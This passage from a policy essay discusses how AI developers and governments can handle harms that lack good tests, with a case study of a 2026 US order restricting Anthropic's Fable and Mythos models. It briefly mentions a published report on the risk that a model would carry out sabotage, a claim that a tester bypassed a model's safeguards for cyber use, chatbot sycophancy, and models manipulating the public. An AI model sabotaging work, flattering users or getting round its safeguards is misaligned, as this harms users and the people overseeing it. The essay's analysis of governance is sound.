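Research on a harm with no good test can lead to a usable one. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance had no part in its release decisions in April 2025, but by September 2026 the company was reporting how Astra behaved in long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. However, research on a vaguer concept may produce nothing, and money spent on it can't be used for testing hacking or biology. Funders could limit the loss by checking after a couple of years whether separate teams using the new method get similar results.

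Until there is a test, a developer has to rely on judgement, but it can set out its reasoning for others to examine. Anthropic has started doing this even in a domain that has tests. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would carry out sabotage. Under its current recommendations for the industry, a developer would likewise have to make a strong case that a danger is under control, but no particular test would decide the matter. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that people may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

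For concentration of power, a company could ask election officials, historians and lawyers to work through a scenario, such as a disputed election in which one side controls the AI agents that run government offices. The exercise might reveal a step at which a safeguard would help, such as requiring a named official to approve certain orders, though like any war game it wouldn't produce a reliable probability. The participants' judgements would be easier to check later if they each wrote down their predictions before discussing them and stated what would change their minds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly requires the company's justification for accepting a risk to include foreseeable conditions in which it might no longer hold.

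### The case against acting without measures

If nobody can check whether a model has broken a rule, the people in charge can apply the rule however they like. A dispute in June 2026 shows the danger. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

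*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards, making the model usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that were no worse than what other public models could produce. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode helped turn a nominally voluntary federal framework into a licensing system in practice.

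The objection is strongest for harms that lack tests. This dispute was about hacking, which is one of the easiest domains to score. Good tests did not prevent the dispute, but they could have settled part of it, because independent assessors could have given Fable and its competitors the same tasks. If the government had instead accused the models of manipulating the public, neither side could have proved its case, and officials could have made the accusation against any model whose answers they disliked.

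Rozenshtein thinks Congress should establish meaningful standards and a defined process. A process can limit arbitrary decisions even when no test provides a number. For example, a law could require outside assessors, written reasons, the same questions for every comparable model and a right of appeal. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Companies' promises need checks too. OpenAI has promised to block launches on the basis of testers' impressions, but outsiders can't tell whether it keeps that promise unless it publishes the concerns testers raised and its reasons for going ahead.

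Another objection is that concern about unmeasured harm has no limit. Someone can always describe how a model might damage trust, culture or democracy, and no test can refute it. If every such worry could stop a release, companies would release nothing or, more likely, start ignoring the worries. But the break-even calculation gives a rough way to choose. A plausible worry can justify a small step, such as asking someone to study the harm or releasing the model to fewer people at first. A more burdensome step needs a threat model and some evidence that the AI model could cause the harm.

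That evidence can be imperfect. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them, and argues that the first data point is the most valuable. A crude measurement may therefore be an easy first step for a vague worry, provided someone decides beforehand what the company will do with the result.

### Harms that belong to legislatures

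Some diffuse harms would remain even if every model passed every test. It helps to ask whether a developer could prevent a harm by changing its model or how the model is released. OpenAI could make ChatGPT less sycophantic, for example. But if employers are replacing clerks with AI agents, one developer can do little by withholding its agents, because employers can buy from a competitor. The effect on clerks depends on taxes, labour law and public benefits, and legislators can't learn how to change these from testing a model. Concentrated ownership of computing power is likewise a matter for competition authorities.

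OpenAI relied partly on this view when it dropped persuasion from its framework. Anthropic likewise limits its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks, and deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research on social impacts. This division of work is reasonable if someone else takes up the rest. But in February 2026 Anthropic complained that government action on AI safety had been slow. Legislators also lack information that developers have, such as how many people ask a chatbot to make personal decisions for them.

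Some of these harms, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, could weaken legislators' reasons to protect citizens. Developers who think legislation should address a harm can help by publishing usage data early, while legislators still have a reason to act on it.
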